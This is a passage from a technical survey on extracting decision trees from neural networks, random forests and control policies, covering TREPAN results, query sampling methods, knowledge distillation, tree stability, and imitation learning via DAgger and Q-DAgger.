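| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 89.2% | 87.8% |

The extracted trees were 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than the networks. They were more accurate than the directly trained trees on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. On heart disease, the network beat C4.5 by 13.5 points and the extracted tree beat it by 10.8. On protein coding, the margins were 3.8 and 1.1 points. Craven says in the thesis that the tasks were chosen because networks did better than tree learners on them, so the gains over C4.5 can't be assumed to hold for tasks in general.

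On promoters, the tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of test inputs but was only 3.0 points less accurate. Because the task has two classes, either the tree or the network was right whenever they disagreed, so only the network was right on 8.65% of inputs and only the tree on 5.65%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of inputs, so the tree corrected about 60% of the network's errors but made a larger number of new ones.

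On heart disease the same calculation gives 4.3% and 1.6%. That tree copied its network much more closely and corrected only about a tenth of the network's errors.

With 468 promoter examples, the two shares correspond to about 40 and 26 examples. This gives a McNemar statistic of about 2.9, which is too low for significance, so the three-point loss could be due to chance. Craven repeated the experiments in his thesis with at least 10,000 inputs per test and up to 31 tests per tree. Only one of the four tasks, protein coding, showed a statistically significant loss, which had shrunk from 2.7 points to 1.0.

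TREPAN did less well on one of the tasks the thesis added, predicting the stress of each letter in English words. The network was 87.2% accurate, the extracted tree 83.9%, and an improved version of ID2-of-3 trained directly on the data 85.3%. TREPAN's trees averaged 26 tests, compared with 137 for ID2-of-3's. Fidelity kept rising as the extracted trees grew, so the size limit probably caused much of the loss in accuracy.

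### Which parts of the method matter

Craven also removed parts of TREPAN one at a time and measured the effect on fidelity across six tasks. Without queries, fidelity was clearly lower on heart disease, promoters and letter stress. Queries made little difference on voting or protein coding, in the latter case most likely because the dataset has 20,000 examples, so nodes near the leaves still have enough.

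On the remaining task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, queries lowered TREPAN's fidelity from over 95% to 89.3%. Many features in this dataset depend on one another, and Craven attributes the drop to misleading inputs produced by drawing each feature's value independently. The thesis version of TREPAN tries to capture some of these dependencies by re-estimating the distributions at lower nodes from the training examples that reach them, but this made almost no difference on any of the six tasks. Ignoring the distributions and drawing every value with equal probability was worse still, with the biggest drop on the telephone data. So queries help when training data is scarce, provided the invented inputs resemble real ones. Better ways of drawing these inputs can help more than the re-estimation did.

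The m-of-n tests were most useful on promoters, where a tree with one such test had higher fidelity than much larger trees with single-feature tests. Splitting the worst leaf first lets the user stop at any size, but growing the tree a whole level at a time gave about the same fidelity.

### Small trees with long tests

TREPAN's trees look very small if one counts only the tests, but less so if one counts the symbols inside them.

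| Task | C4.5: tests, symbols | ID2-of-3: tests, symbols | TREPAN: tests, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5, 17.5 | 15.7, 48.8 | 11.8, 20.8 |
| Promoters | 11.2, 11.2 | 12.6, 47.5 | 9.2, 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 155.0, 155.0 | 66.0, 455.3 | 10.0, 36.0 |
| Voting | 20.1, 20.1 | 19.2, 77.3 | 11.2, 20.8 |

On protein coding, TREPAN's tree used 10 tests to C4.5's 155, and fewer than a quarter as many symbols. The two methods used about the same number of symbols on heart disease and voting, but TREPAN used twice as many as C4.5 on promoters. The gap on promoters was wider in the thesis's larger experiments, where TREPAN used 105.5 symbols and C4.5 used 7.0.

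One tree in the thesis, which predicts whether a DNA fragment codes for protein, has only two tests. Its features record which codons (three-letter DNA words) the fragment contains. The tree predicts "coding" if the fragment passes an 11-of-13 test and fails a 14-of-28 test. The 14-of-28 test is far more compact than the equivalent set of about 40 million ordinary if-then rules, but a reader still has to check 28 codons and count, and the result is hard to interpret biologically.

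Three conditions in the 11-of-13 test require the absence of taa, tag and tga, the codons that end a protein. A fragment from the middle of a gene shouldn't contain any of these, but the test can still pass when any two conditions fail. A biologist can spot this likely mistake by reading the tree, but would find it very hard to spot in the network's 2,641 weights.

Symbol counts only approximate how well people understand a tree. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) tested understanding in an online study with trees about finance and medicine. Their version of TREPAN, Trepan Reloaded, uses an ontology, which is a formal map of a field's concepts from general to specific. It favors tests on features that belong to more general concepts. Participants understood these trees significantly better than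 standard TREPAN trees, judging by their speed, correct answers and own ratings, and the trees lost little fidelity. This suggests that readability depends on which features a tree tests as well as on how many symbols it has.

The networks in all these experiments were tiny by current standards. Those for heart disease had 267 weights on average, and even the groups of twenty networks for the telephone task had about 10,800 in total. Network size is not itself an obstacle, since TREPAN never uses the weights, but the number of features is more of a problem. In the worst case, the time to build one m-of-n test grows with the cube of the number of features and the square of the number of inputs, so ten times as many features could take a thousand times as long.

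### The exchange-rate network

The dollar-mark network was a more realistic trial because other researchers had trained it without planning for extraction. It started with 69 features, such as interest rates and currency futures, and pruning during training left 20. Over 216 test days, the network predicted the direction correctly on 133 and the extracted tree on 131, a loss of one percentage point at about 80% fidelity. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, the journal article about this study, describes the tree as equal to the network in accuracy, which is fair given the two-day gap.

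C4.5, trained directly, was right on 114 days, as many as the rule of predicting the same direction as yesterday. Giving it only the network's 20 features raised its accuracy from 52.8% to 54.6%, so the network's selection of features explains little of the extracted tree's advantage. The improved ID2-of-3 reached 59.3%. The extracted tree was also smaller, with 5 tests and 14 symbols, while the directly trained trees had 53 to 103 tests. None of the accuracy differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

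The tree reached almost all of its 80% fidelity with the first test, and later tests hardly improved it. Craven attributes this to the network's forecasts clustering around zero, where tiny changes flip the prediction between up and down. The tree followed the larger movements better. In simulated trading, its profits closely tracked the network's, and the best directly trained tree ended about ten percentage points behind.

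### Later variants

*X-TREPAN* (Karim and Zhou, 2015) extended the method to networks whose connections skip layers and to numerical predictions sorted into several classes. On a body-fat dataset, X-TREPAN was right on 61 of 63 test cases and TREPAN on 58. On a dataset of power outages, the paper's text gives X-TREPAN's accuracy as 92%, but its table of correct and incorrect answers gives 85%. Karim and Zhou do not report fidelity, so their results are weak evidence of an improvement.

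*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many queries are needed so that a tree with few errors on them is likely to have high fidelity on new inputs from the same distribution. For a tree with three tests and at most 10 errors, 277 queries guarantee a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% confidence. The paper's algorithm, TREPAC, extracted trees from four language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, birthplace and occupation, and the most common rule in those trees was that a nurse is "she".

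The template allows only 360 sentences, but some of the larger trees in the study call for up to 546 queries. Running each model on all 360 sentences would have given the exact fidelity, making a guarantee unnecessary. The calculation would be more useful where nobody can list all the inputs, but it requires many queries because it has to cover every tree the algorithm could have chosen. Checking one finished tree on fresh inputs takes far fewer.

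The guarantee also doesn't carry over to TREPAN, because drawing extra inputs for each node changes the distribution the examples come from. Ozaki and colleagues leave that case to future work. TREPAC draws all its inputs at the start, so its lower nodes run short of examples, as C4.5's do.

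## Choosing the query inputs, the labels and the kind of tree

TREPAN draws each feature of its new inputs separately, labels the inputs with the network's chosen class, and grows a tree with m-of-n tests. Researchers have tried alternatives to all three choices. Much of this work extracts trees from random forests instead of neural networks. A random forest is a set of decision trees, often hundreds, that are each grown on a random sample of the data and vote on the answer. Most of the lessons apply to networks too.

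### Where the inputs come from

Drawing features separately can produce impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man. Breiman and Shang stayed closer to the data in their born-again trees (1996). They took a real record, replaced some of its values with values that other records had for the same features, and labelled the result with an ensemble of trees. Repeating this gives as much training data as anyone wants, and a single tree grown on that data replaces the ensemble. Replacing very few values produces near copies of the old records, which add little, while replacing every value makes the features independent, as in TREPAN, and allows impossible inputs again.

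Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, point out another weakness, which affects the lower nodes. The born-again method draws inputs from the whole population and can only use those that happen to reach the node in question. If one input in a hundred reaches a node, 100,000 draws leave 1,000 for choosing its test. Their own method, like TREPAN, draws new inputs for each node, but from a richer model of the data:

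1. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs. The mixture treats the data as coming from several groups, each with its own average and spread for every feature.
2. At a leaf, combine the tests on the path from the root. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, so together they set at most a lower and an upper limit for each feature.
3. Work out how common each group is within those limits, pick a group with that probability, and draw each feature from the group's bell curve, cut off at the limits.
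4. Label the inputs with the teacher and find the best test. Split whichever leaf gains most, and repeat until the tree reaches the chosen size.

Suppose 70% of patients belong to a group with an average age of 30, and 30% to a group with an average age of 70, both with a standard deviation of 10 years. A path that requires an age above 60 admits 0.13% of the younger group and 84% of the older one. After weighting by group size, 99.6% of the new patients at this node come from the older group, with blood pressures and prescriptions drawn from that group's distributions. The mixture captures some of the dependence between features that TREPAN ignores. Within a group the features are still independent, so the method avoids generating pregnant men only if the fitted groups separate the sexes.

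Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough samples per node the tree converges to the one a greedy learner would grow from unlimited data. This removes sampling error, but a greedy tree can still imitate the network poorly, as it did on the XOR task.

They compared their trees with those of CART, a standard tree learner, trained only on the teacher's answers to the training inputs. They measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's "yes" answers that match the teacher's and the share of the teacher's "yes" answers that the tree reproduces. It equals 1 for perfect agreement. In six comparisons on three medical datasets, their trees scored 0.003 to 0.082 higher than CART's. The largest gain was for a forest trained on prostate cancer data (0.900 against 0.818), which covered only 97 patients. This fits Craven's finding that queries help most when data is scarce.

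A poor choice of inputs can reduce a tree's performance far more than its fidelity. In a shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), the same researchers extracted trees from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a return of 200.0. Their tree agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test states and earned 190.0, while CART's tree agreed on 83.8% and earned 35.6. CART had only 100 recorded states to learn from, and these probably included few of the states in which a wrong push makes the pole fall.

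For classifiers, it helps to measure fidelity separately on invented inputs and on real held-out records. If a tree agrees with its teacher on, say, 98% of the invented inputs but only 88% of the real ones, the invented inputs are probably unrealistic, and the tree has used its splits on cases that don't occur.

The teacher's performance is also worth checking before generating thousands of queries. The random forest in Bastani and colleagues' diabetes experiment had an F1 score of 0.24 on the true diagnoses. About 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, so if the rate was similar among the test patients, a model that called everyone high-risk would have scored 0.21. A faithful tree could help someone find the faults in such a forest, but would be a poor replacement for it.

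Yichen Zhou and Hooker used a simpler method in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (2016; this is a different Zhou from the one who wrote the 2004 paper on rule extraction). They took the real records that reach a node and added a little random noise to each value, or occasionally changed a category to a neighbouring one. This preserves most relationships between the features, but the new inputs always stay close to the data.

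More recent work chooses each query based on earlier answers. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies attackers who want to copy a model by querying it. When the target was a decision tree trained on income or reoffending data, the paper's attack reached perfect fidelity with fewer queries than competing attacks. A network's decision boundaries rarely run parallel to the feature axes, so an axis-aligned tree copied from a network can't be expected to reach perfect fidelity.

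In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model chose the query inputs. It had a calculator and query access to models that predict death or dependency, and it took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls per audited model. Its surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement), compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. For a patient with a 50% risk, these gaps are about 3 and 5 percentage points.

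### Classes or probabilities

Most classifiers calculate a probability for every class and report the class with the highest one. The surrogate can learn from either the probabilities or the reported class. If the teacher gives one patient a 51% chance of disease and another a 99% chance, both get the same label, so a tree trained on labels learns the near-tie as if it were a firm answer. Craven's dollar-mark tree had this problem.

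Probabilities also help in choosing tests. Suppose the teacher answers "yes" to every query at some node, with probabilities between 55% and 99%. A tree trained on class labels would stop splitting there, but a tree trained on probabilities can still split on a pattern in them, which may point towards the region where the answer changes. Probabilities add even more information when there are many classes. The label for a handwritten digit is one of ten symbols, whereas the ten probabilities also show that a particular 3 looks a little like an 8 and nothing like a 1.

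A very confident teacher hides most of this, since its probabilities are nearly 0 or 1. The usual remedy is a *temperature* τ, a number that divides the teacher's raw scores (called logits) before they become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

For scores of 5, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. A temperature of 4 gives 57%, 27% and 16%, so the ranking of the lower-scoring classes influences the surrogate much more.

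A small tree fitted to the teacher's probabilities may waste tests on telling 70% from 99%, which changes no decision. If the surrogate only has to output a class, a small probability error combined with low fidelity is a sign of this. Some teachers also return only the class, so there are no probabilities to fit.

The best-known test of probabilities is Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. An ordinary tree sends each input down one branch. A soft tree sends it down both, with probabilities. At node i, the probability of going right is

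$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big),$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $w_i$ holds one weight per input feature, $b_i$ is a constant and β controls how sharp the decision is. The probability $P^\ell(x)$ of reaching leaf ℓ is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a fixed distribution $Q^\ell$ over the classes.

Because everything varies smoothly, gradient descent can train all the tests at once, instead of choosing them one by one from the root. For a target distribution T, Frosst and Hinton describe the loss as the cross-entropy at each leaf weighted by the probability of reaching it, which is

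$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k.$$

The formula printed in the paper has an extra logarithm around the sum, which must be a mistake because it would take the logarithm of a negative number. The paper also adds a penalty for nodes that send almost everything one way, since training otherwise got stuck there.

| Task | Teacher's accuracy | Soft tree trained on true labels | Soft tree trained with the teacher |
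|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Connect4 (outcome of a board game) | not reported | 78.63% | 80.60% |
| Letter recognition | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

On MNIST, training on the network's labels closed about half of the accuracy gap between tree and network. The tree still misclassified 324 of 10,000 images, about four times the network's 79. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the bound on accuracy loss implies it is at most 97.55%. On letter recognition, where ECLAIRE's rules also did poorly, the network's labels closed only a sixth of the gap. Better labels help little when a tree is too small or the wrong shape for its task.

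The experiment compares true labels with a blend of true labels and network probabilities, and includes no tree trained on the network's classes alone. But a network that is right on 99% of digits would give nearly the same classes as the true labels, so most of the gain on MNIST probably came from the probabilities. Ordinary decision trees can benefit as well as soft trees. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) trained them on a network's logits for MNIST, and they beat trees trained on the labels at every depth tried.

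### Students that could match their teacher and don't

Imitation can fail even if the inputs and labels are good and the surrogate is large enough. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to copy others of the same design, so a student could have matched its teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. With enough examples, a small network trained on MNIST agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. For a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% no matter how many artificial images they added.

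They also measured agreement on the images used for the copying, and it was often imperfect there too. It was 95% with 50,000 artificial images and fell to 60% when the images were heavily distorted. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement only from 79% to 83%. Starting the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights made no difference when the teacher's share was 25% or less, but at 37.5% agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The student could therefore represent the teacher, but training did not reach that solution when the starting weights were too far from the teacher's.

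This applies most directly to soft trees, which also learn by gradient descent. Greedy trees have a similar problem, as with XOR. So one should also measure fidelity on the queries used for training. If fidelity is low there, the surrogate is too small or the search has failed, and more queries of the same kind won't help. If fidelity is high there but low on fresh inputs, more or better queries should help.

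Stanton and colleagues also warn against relying on a fidelity figure alone. Two models that are right on 75% and 95% of inputs must agree on at least 70%, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. The researchers therefore trained students on an unrelated teacher as a control, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

Higher fidelity did not always improve accuracy. Using more artificial images raised fidelity but lowered accuracy when one network copied another of the same design, while it raised both when the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no statistically significant correlation between a student language model's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

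### Axis-aligned, oblique and soft trees

An axis-aligned tree is the easiest to read, but it can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. If fidelity rises slowly as the tree grows, and the same two or three features recur with slightly different thresholds, the boundary is probably diagonal. An oblique tree can then represent it with far fewer tests, though each test is harder to read.

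Soft trees can have too many weights for most readers to follow. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each test in a soft tree has a weight for every pixel, so a full tree with eight levels of tests has 255 tests and about 200,000 weights. Frosst and Hinton explain a decision by displaying the weights along one path as pictures. This works tolerably for digits and game boards because the weights form visible shapes, but the weights for a table of patient records would not form a picture.

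To keep explanations short, Frosst and Hinton take the answer from the single most probable leaf. Averaging all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but then every test in the tree contributes to every decision. The most probable leaf is not always the one reached by taking the likelier branch at each test. Suppose the root sends an input right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. If the right node splits it evenly, each of its leaves gets 0.3. If the left node sends it to one leaf with probability 0.9, that leaf gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and is the most probable. The soft tree can therefore give a different answer from an ordinary tree that follows the likelier branches, so anyone who converts one into the other has to measure fidelity again.

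*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) suggests that tree learners borrowing from neural networks can imitate a model better than greedy ones. The paper fits small surrogates to a model's behaviour around a single prediction and scores them by R², where 1 is a perfect fit. On a diabetes dataset, the neural tree scored 0.920 and the greedy tree 0.562. A plain linear model scored 0.886, only slightly less than the neural tree. On three harder datasets, every surrogate scored below 0.7. These surrogates approximate the model only near one input, so they can't replace it.

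Another alternative to greedy search is an exact solver, which looks for the best tree of a limited size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that solvers built for ordinary tree learning could be reused by replacing the true labels with the teacher's outputs. Such a solver would find the XOR tree that greedy methods miss.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison on tabular data. It covers 12 ways of turning a random forest into something readable, tested on 67 benchmark datasets and 11 simulations, and no method won on everything. For predicting numbers, the best general performer was SLIM, which grows a tree and puts a small linear model in each leaf. For classification it was inTrees, which collects rules from the forest's own trees and arranges them in a list. CART and CTree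 trees trained on the forest's answers were useful alternatives. CTree picks the feature by a statistical test before it looks for a threshold, which makes it less biased than CART towards features with many possible thresholds.

inTrees scores its rules against the true outcomes, not against the forest's answers, so the leading method for classification was one that doesn't aim at fidelity. This supports Zhou's advice from 2004 for anyone who wants a replacement and has reliable labels. Mairhöfer and colleagues also found that the methods closest to the forest's predictions were not always the ones that used the same variables. That matters for explaining a forest, but much less for replacing it.

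### Merging an ensemble into one exact tree

If the teacher is a tree ensemble, a single tree can reproduce it exactly. The ensemble's thresholds together divide the input space into a grid, and its prediction is constant within each cell. Vidal and Schiffer, in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), look for the smallest single tree that gives the same prediction as the ensemble in every cell. Breiman and Shang's born-again tree, by contrast, was only meant to approximate its teacher.

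The method is dynamic programming, which solves small regions first and reuses the results. For a block R of neighbouring cells, the smallest possible depth is 0 if the ensemble gives one answer throughout R. Otherwise it is

$$\text{depth}(R) = 1 + \min_t \max\big(\text{depth}(R_{\text{below } t}),\ \text{depth}(R_{\text{above } t})\big),$$

where t runs over the thresholds that cut R in two. To minimise the number of leaves, one adds the two parts instead of taking the larger.

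For example, an ensemble might have three one-test trees that vote "yes" if x > 2, x > 5 and y > 4 respectively. The majority is "yes" above x = 5, "no" up to x = 2, and depends on y in between. A single tree that starts with x > 2 needs three levels of tests. One that starts with y > 4 needs two, because it then tests x > 2 if y > 4 and x > 5 otherwise. Both have four leaves. The recursion tries both and keeps the second.

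The running time depends mainly on the number of blocks. A feature with ten thresholds has 66 possible ranges, so five such features give about 1.25 billion blocks and ten give more than $10^{18}$. The problem is NP-hard, and *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that the running time eventually grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and Schiffer also give a faster method whose trees are exact but not always the smallest.

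The exact tree can be as deep as the sum of the depths of all the trees in the ensemble, so ten trees of depth 3 could need 30 levels. Large forests often contain redundancy that keeps the merged tree well below this limit, but many of its branches still do little to classify actual records. Cutting those branches makes the tree easier to read, but its answers are no longer guaranteed to match the ensemble's, so its fidelity has to be measured.

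### Two runs, two trees

Extraction by queries draws inputs at random, so two runs on the same teacher can produce trees that look quite different. At each node the learner picks the test with the highest score. If blood pressure and the number of prescriptions separate the patients almost equally well, a slightly different batch of queries can change which one it picks, and every test below may then change too.

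Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from their diabetes forest with their own method and ten with the born-again tree method, then counted how many corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, their trees matched on 52% of nodes and born-again trees on 22%. With 20,000, the figures rose to 67% and 25%. Both methods drew from the same Gaussian mixture, so the difference comes from sampling afresh at every node.

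Zhou and Hooker turned the problem into a calculation of how many queries a node needs. They score a test by the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares and, like entropy, is zero for a pure group. The difference between two tests' scores varies from batch to batch roughly as a bell curve, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. From this they estimate the probability p that a fresh batch of n queries would reverse the order of the two tests. If p is above the tolerated risk α, the number of queries has to grow to about

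$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2,$$

where $Z_p$ is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability p. Suppose the best test leads after 1,000 queries, with p = 0.3 and α = 0.1. Then the node needs about 6,000 queries. If the race is closer and p = 0.45, it needs about 104,000. To deal with many rival tests, the method adds up their values of p and drops those that are clearly worse. It stops at a fixed maximum, because two tests that are exactly tied would keep it going for ever.

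*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) tested how the maximum number of queries per node affects the extracted tree, using a forest of 100 trees and a simulated problem with five features. A five-level tree was extracted 100 times with each maximum: 10,000, 100,000 and a million queries. Fidelity was about 95% and hardly changed with the maximum, but all 100 runs produced the same tree only when the maximum was a million. Instability therefore can't be detected from fidelity, only by repeating the extraction.

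Their practical example was an 88-question depression questionnaire answered by 836 patients, of whom 257 had severe depression. With at most 500,000 queries per node, 86 of 100 runs gave the same tree. That tree uses at most five questions per patient and matches the forest's prediction about 90% of the time. For comparison, a tool that never diagnosed severe depression would be right for 69% of these patients.

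Choosing which feature to test takes most of the queries, and choosing the threshold takes comparatively few. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) treats the two choices separately. By its formula, if a single threshold is best and the queries are evenly spread, about 150 queries are enough to locate that threshold to within 1% of the feature's range with 95% confidence.

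Other surrogates have the same problem. *φ-Table* (2025) fitted linear models to black-box predictions and repeated the fit 20 times on each dataset. Fidelity was moderate on two datasets with stable coefficients, but it was also moderate on California house prices, where the coefficients were the least stable of all the datasets.

How reproducible a tree needs to be depends on what it is for. Zhou and colleagues argue that a tree meant to reveal something about the teacher has to be reproducible, whereas a tree that replaces the teacher can fairly explain its own predictions even if chance helped to shape it. That seems right, but chance can still affect what a replacement predicts. Two trees from different runs that each agree with the teacher on 95% of inputs can disagree with each other on as many as 10%, so some patients' diagnoses may depend on which tree is deployed.

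Adding queries removes only the variation that comes from sampling them at random. A forest trained on a different sample of patients could still lead to a different tree, even if each split is stable across query samples. Zhou and colleagues left that source of variation to future work.

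## Copying a control policy into a decision tree

A policy's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, change its next input. If a controller pushes a cart the wrong way, it next faces a state that a better controller would have avoided. This is how the CART tree in the earlier pole-balancing experiment could agree with its teacher on most test states and still earn less than a fifth of the teacher's return. Extraction methods for policies therefore have to choose their queries differently, and the best-known of them, VIPER, also considers how much each mistake reduces the return.

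### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of a control task is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode lasts at most T steps, where T is the horizon.

Cart-pole, the task in that experiment, is the standard small example. At each step the policy pushes the cart left or right. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. In the version that Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) describe in *MoËT*, each step earns a reward of 1 and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the highest possible return is 200. The episode ends early if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the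 centre.

### Why copying recorded actions fails

The obvious way to extract a policy is behaviour cloning, which means running the trained network (the teacher), recording each state with the action taken, and training a tree on the records. The records contain only states that the teacher reached. In a pole-balancing task, for example, a good teacher never lets the pole tilt far, so the tree gets almost no examples of a badly tilted pole. The tree's first mistake can lead to a state unlike any in its training data, where its choice of action is little better than a guess and it makes more mistakes.

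Suppose a surrogate earns one point per step but has a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, after which it earns nothing. It loses about 5 points on average in a 100-step episode and about 19 in a 200-step episode. Doubling the episode length nearly quadruples the loss because there are twice as many chances to fail and each failure loses, on average, the points from about twice as many steps.

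*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general bound on how much worse a surrogate can do than its teacher. If the surrogate disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the surrogate's total cost over T steps exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. On some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically with T.

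This happened in their experiments with two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they trained a linear controller on a human player's steering. The track floats in space, and the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps they recorded. Most of the laps were very similar, so extra ones didn't help the controller learn to recover from its own errors. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The controller trained to copy it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, because the recordings had no examples of what to do there.

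More recent theory gives better guarantees for plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a surrogate more the less probability it gives to the teacher's action. They proved that the shortfall in return needn't grow faster than the episode length T if the teacher is deterministic, the same policy is used at every time step, and the class of possible surrogates contains the teacher. Without further assumptions, querying the teacher during training can't improve on this guarantee.

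A small tree doesn't meet the last condition, because it generally can't reproduce a network exactly. (ReLU networks can be converted into exact trees, but these are often far too big to read.) *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the loss from this kind of mismatch *misspecification error*, and neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. The new results therefore don't help much with extracting a small tree, and the choice of states still matters.

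### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the missing states by putting the surrogate in control:

1. Run the teacher and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Train a surrogate on the records.
3. Run the surrogate, and query the teacher for the action it would have taken in each state the surrogate reaches.
4. Add these states and actions to the earlier records, and train a new surrogate on all of them.
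5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

If the cart-pole surrogate lets the pole tilt, the next round's training data includes tilted poles and the pushes that would have kept them upright. The algorithm needs a teacher that can label any state on demand, which is hard for a human driver but easy for a trained network.

On the racing track, DAgger used about 1,000 records per round. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after fifteen. In the Mario game, where a stage is 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the surrogate covered about 2,980 units on average. Letting the teacher take over some of the steps in the early rounds raised this to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that, without this help, Mario was stuck in the same place in much of the early data.

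### The cost of one wrong action

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, although some matter far more than others. The teacher's *Q-function* can be used to measure how much each one matters. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. V(s) is the expected return from following the teacher from s onward, so it equals Q(s, a) when a is the teacher's own action. V(s) − Q(s, a) is therefore the expected return lost by departing from the teacher once.

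In a cart-pole episode with 150 steps left, the teacher can recover from a push in either direction if the pole is upright, so both actions have a Q-value of 150. If the pole is about to pass the 12-degree limit, the right push still has a Q-value of 150, but the wrong one ends the episode, so its Q-value is about 150 lower. States like this are called *critical states*.

These costs add up exactly to the surrogate's total loss. Write π for the surrogate and $s_t$ for the state it reaches at step t. Then

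$$\text{return}_T - \text{return}_S = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big],$$

where the subscripts T and S on the left stand for teacher and surrogate. To see why, imagine that the surrogate acts for the first t steps and the teacher finishes the episode. Letting the surrogate act for one more step lowers the expected return by V − Q at that step. If one keeps extending the surrogate's turn until it covers the whole episode, these small losses sum to the difference between the two returns.

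DAgger's bound follows from this. Let ε be the share of steps at which the surrogate disagrees with the teacher, measured on the states the surrogate itself visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost in any of those states. There are Tε disagreements per episode on average, and each costs at most u, so

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

Here J is the total cost, the negative of the return, and π* is the teacher. DAgger's full theorem guarantees that, after enough rounds, one of its surrogates satisfies this bound up to a constant. In the theorem, ε is the error of the best available surrogate on all the states collected.

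The bound's strength depends on u. If the teacher can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, u stays the same however long the episode is, and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can forfeit the rest of the episode, as in cart-pole, u grows with T and the bound is again on the order of T²ε. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with three small decision processes. Plain copying can lose on the order of T²ε even where recovery takes one step. Where recovery takes k steps, DAgger's loss is on the order of kTε, and where recovery is impossible, every method can lose on the order of T²ε.

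Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed what the algorithm counts. (Bastani also led the earlier work on extracting trees from medical classifiers.) Their Q-DAgger gives each state the weight

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

which is the cost of the worst possible action there. Its ε is the average weight per step, counting only steps where the surrogate disagrees with the teacher. The bound, again up to a constant, becomes

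$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon.$$

The ε's in the two bounds measure different things, so Q-DAgger's bound is not necessarily u times smaller. DAgger's ε is a share between 0 and 1, while Q-DAgger's is an amount of reward that already accounts for how much the mistakes lose. Q-DAgger's bound is much lower only if the disagreements mostly occur where a wrong action loses little reward.

For example, suppose a surrogate disagrees with its teacher at 10 of 200 steps. Nine of these states have a weight of 1, the tenth has a weight of 50, and the largest possible cost u is 200. DAgger's bound on the loss is 200 × 10 = 2,000, which is useless because it is ten times the highest possible return. Q-DAgger's bound is 9 + 50 = 59.

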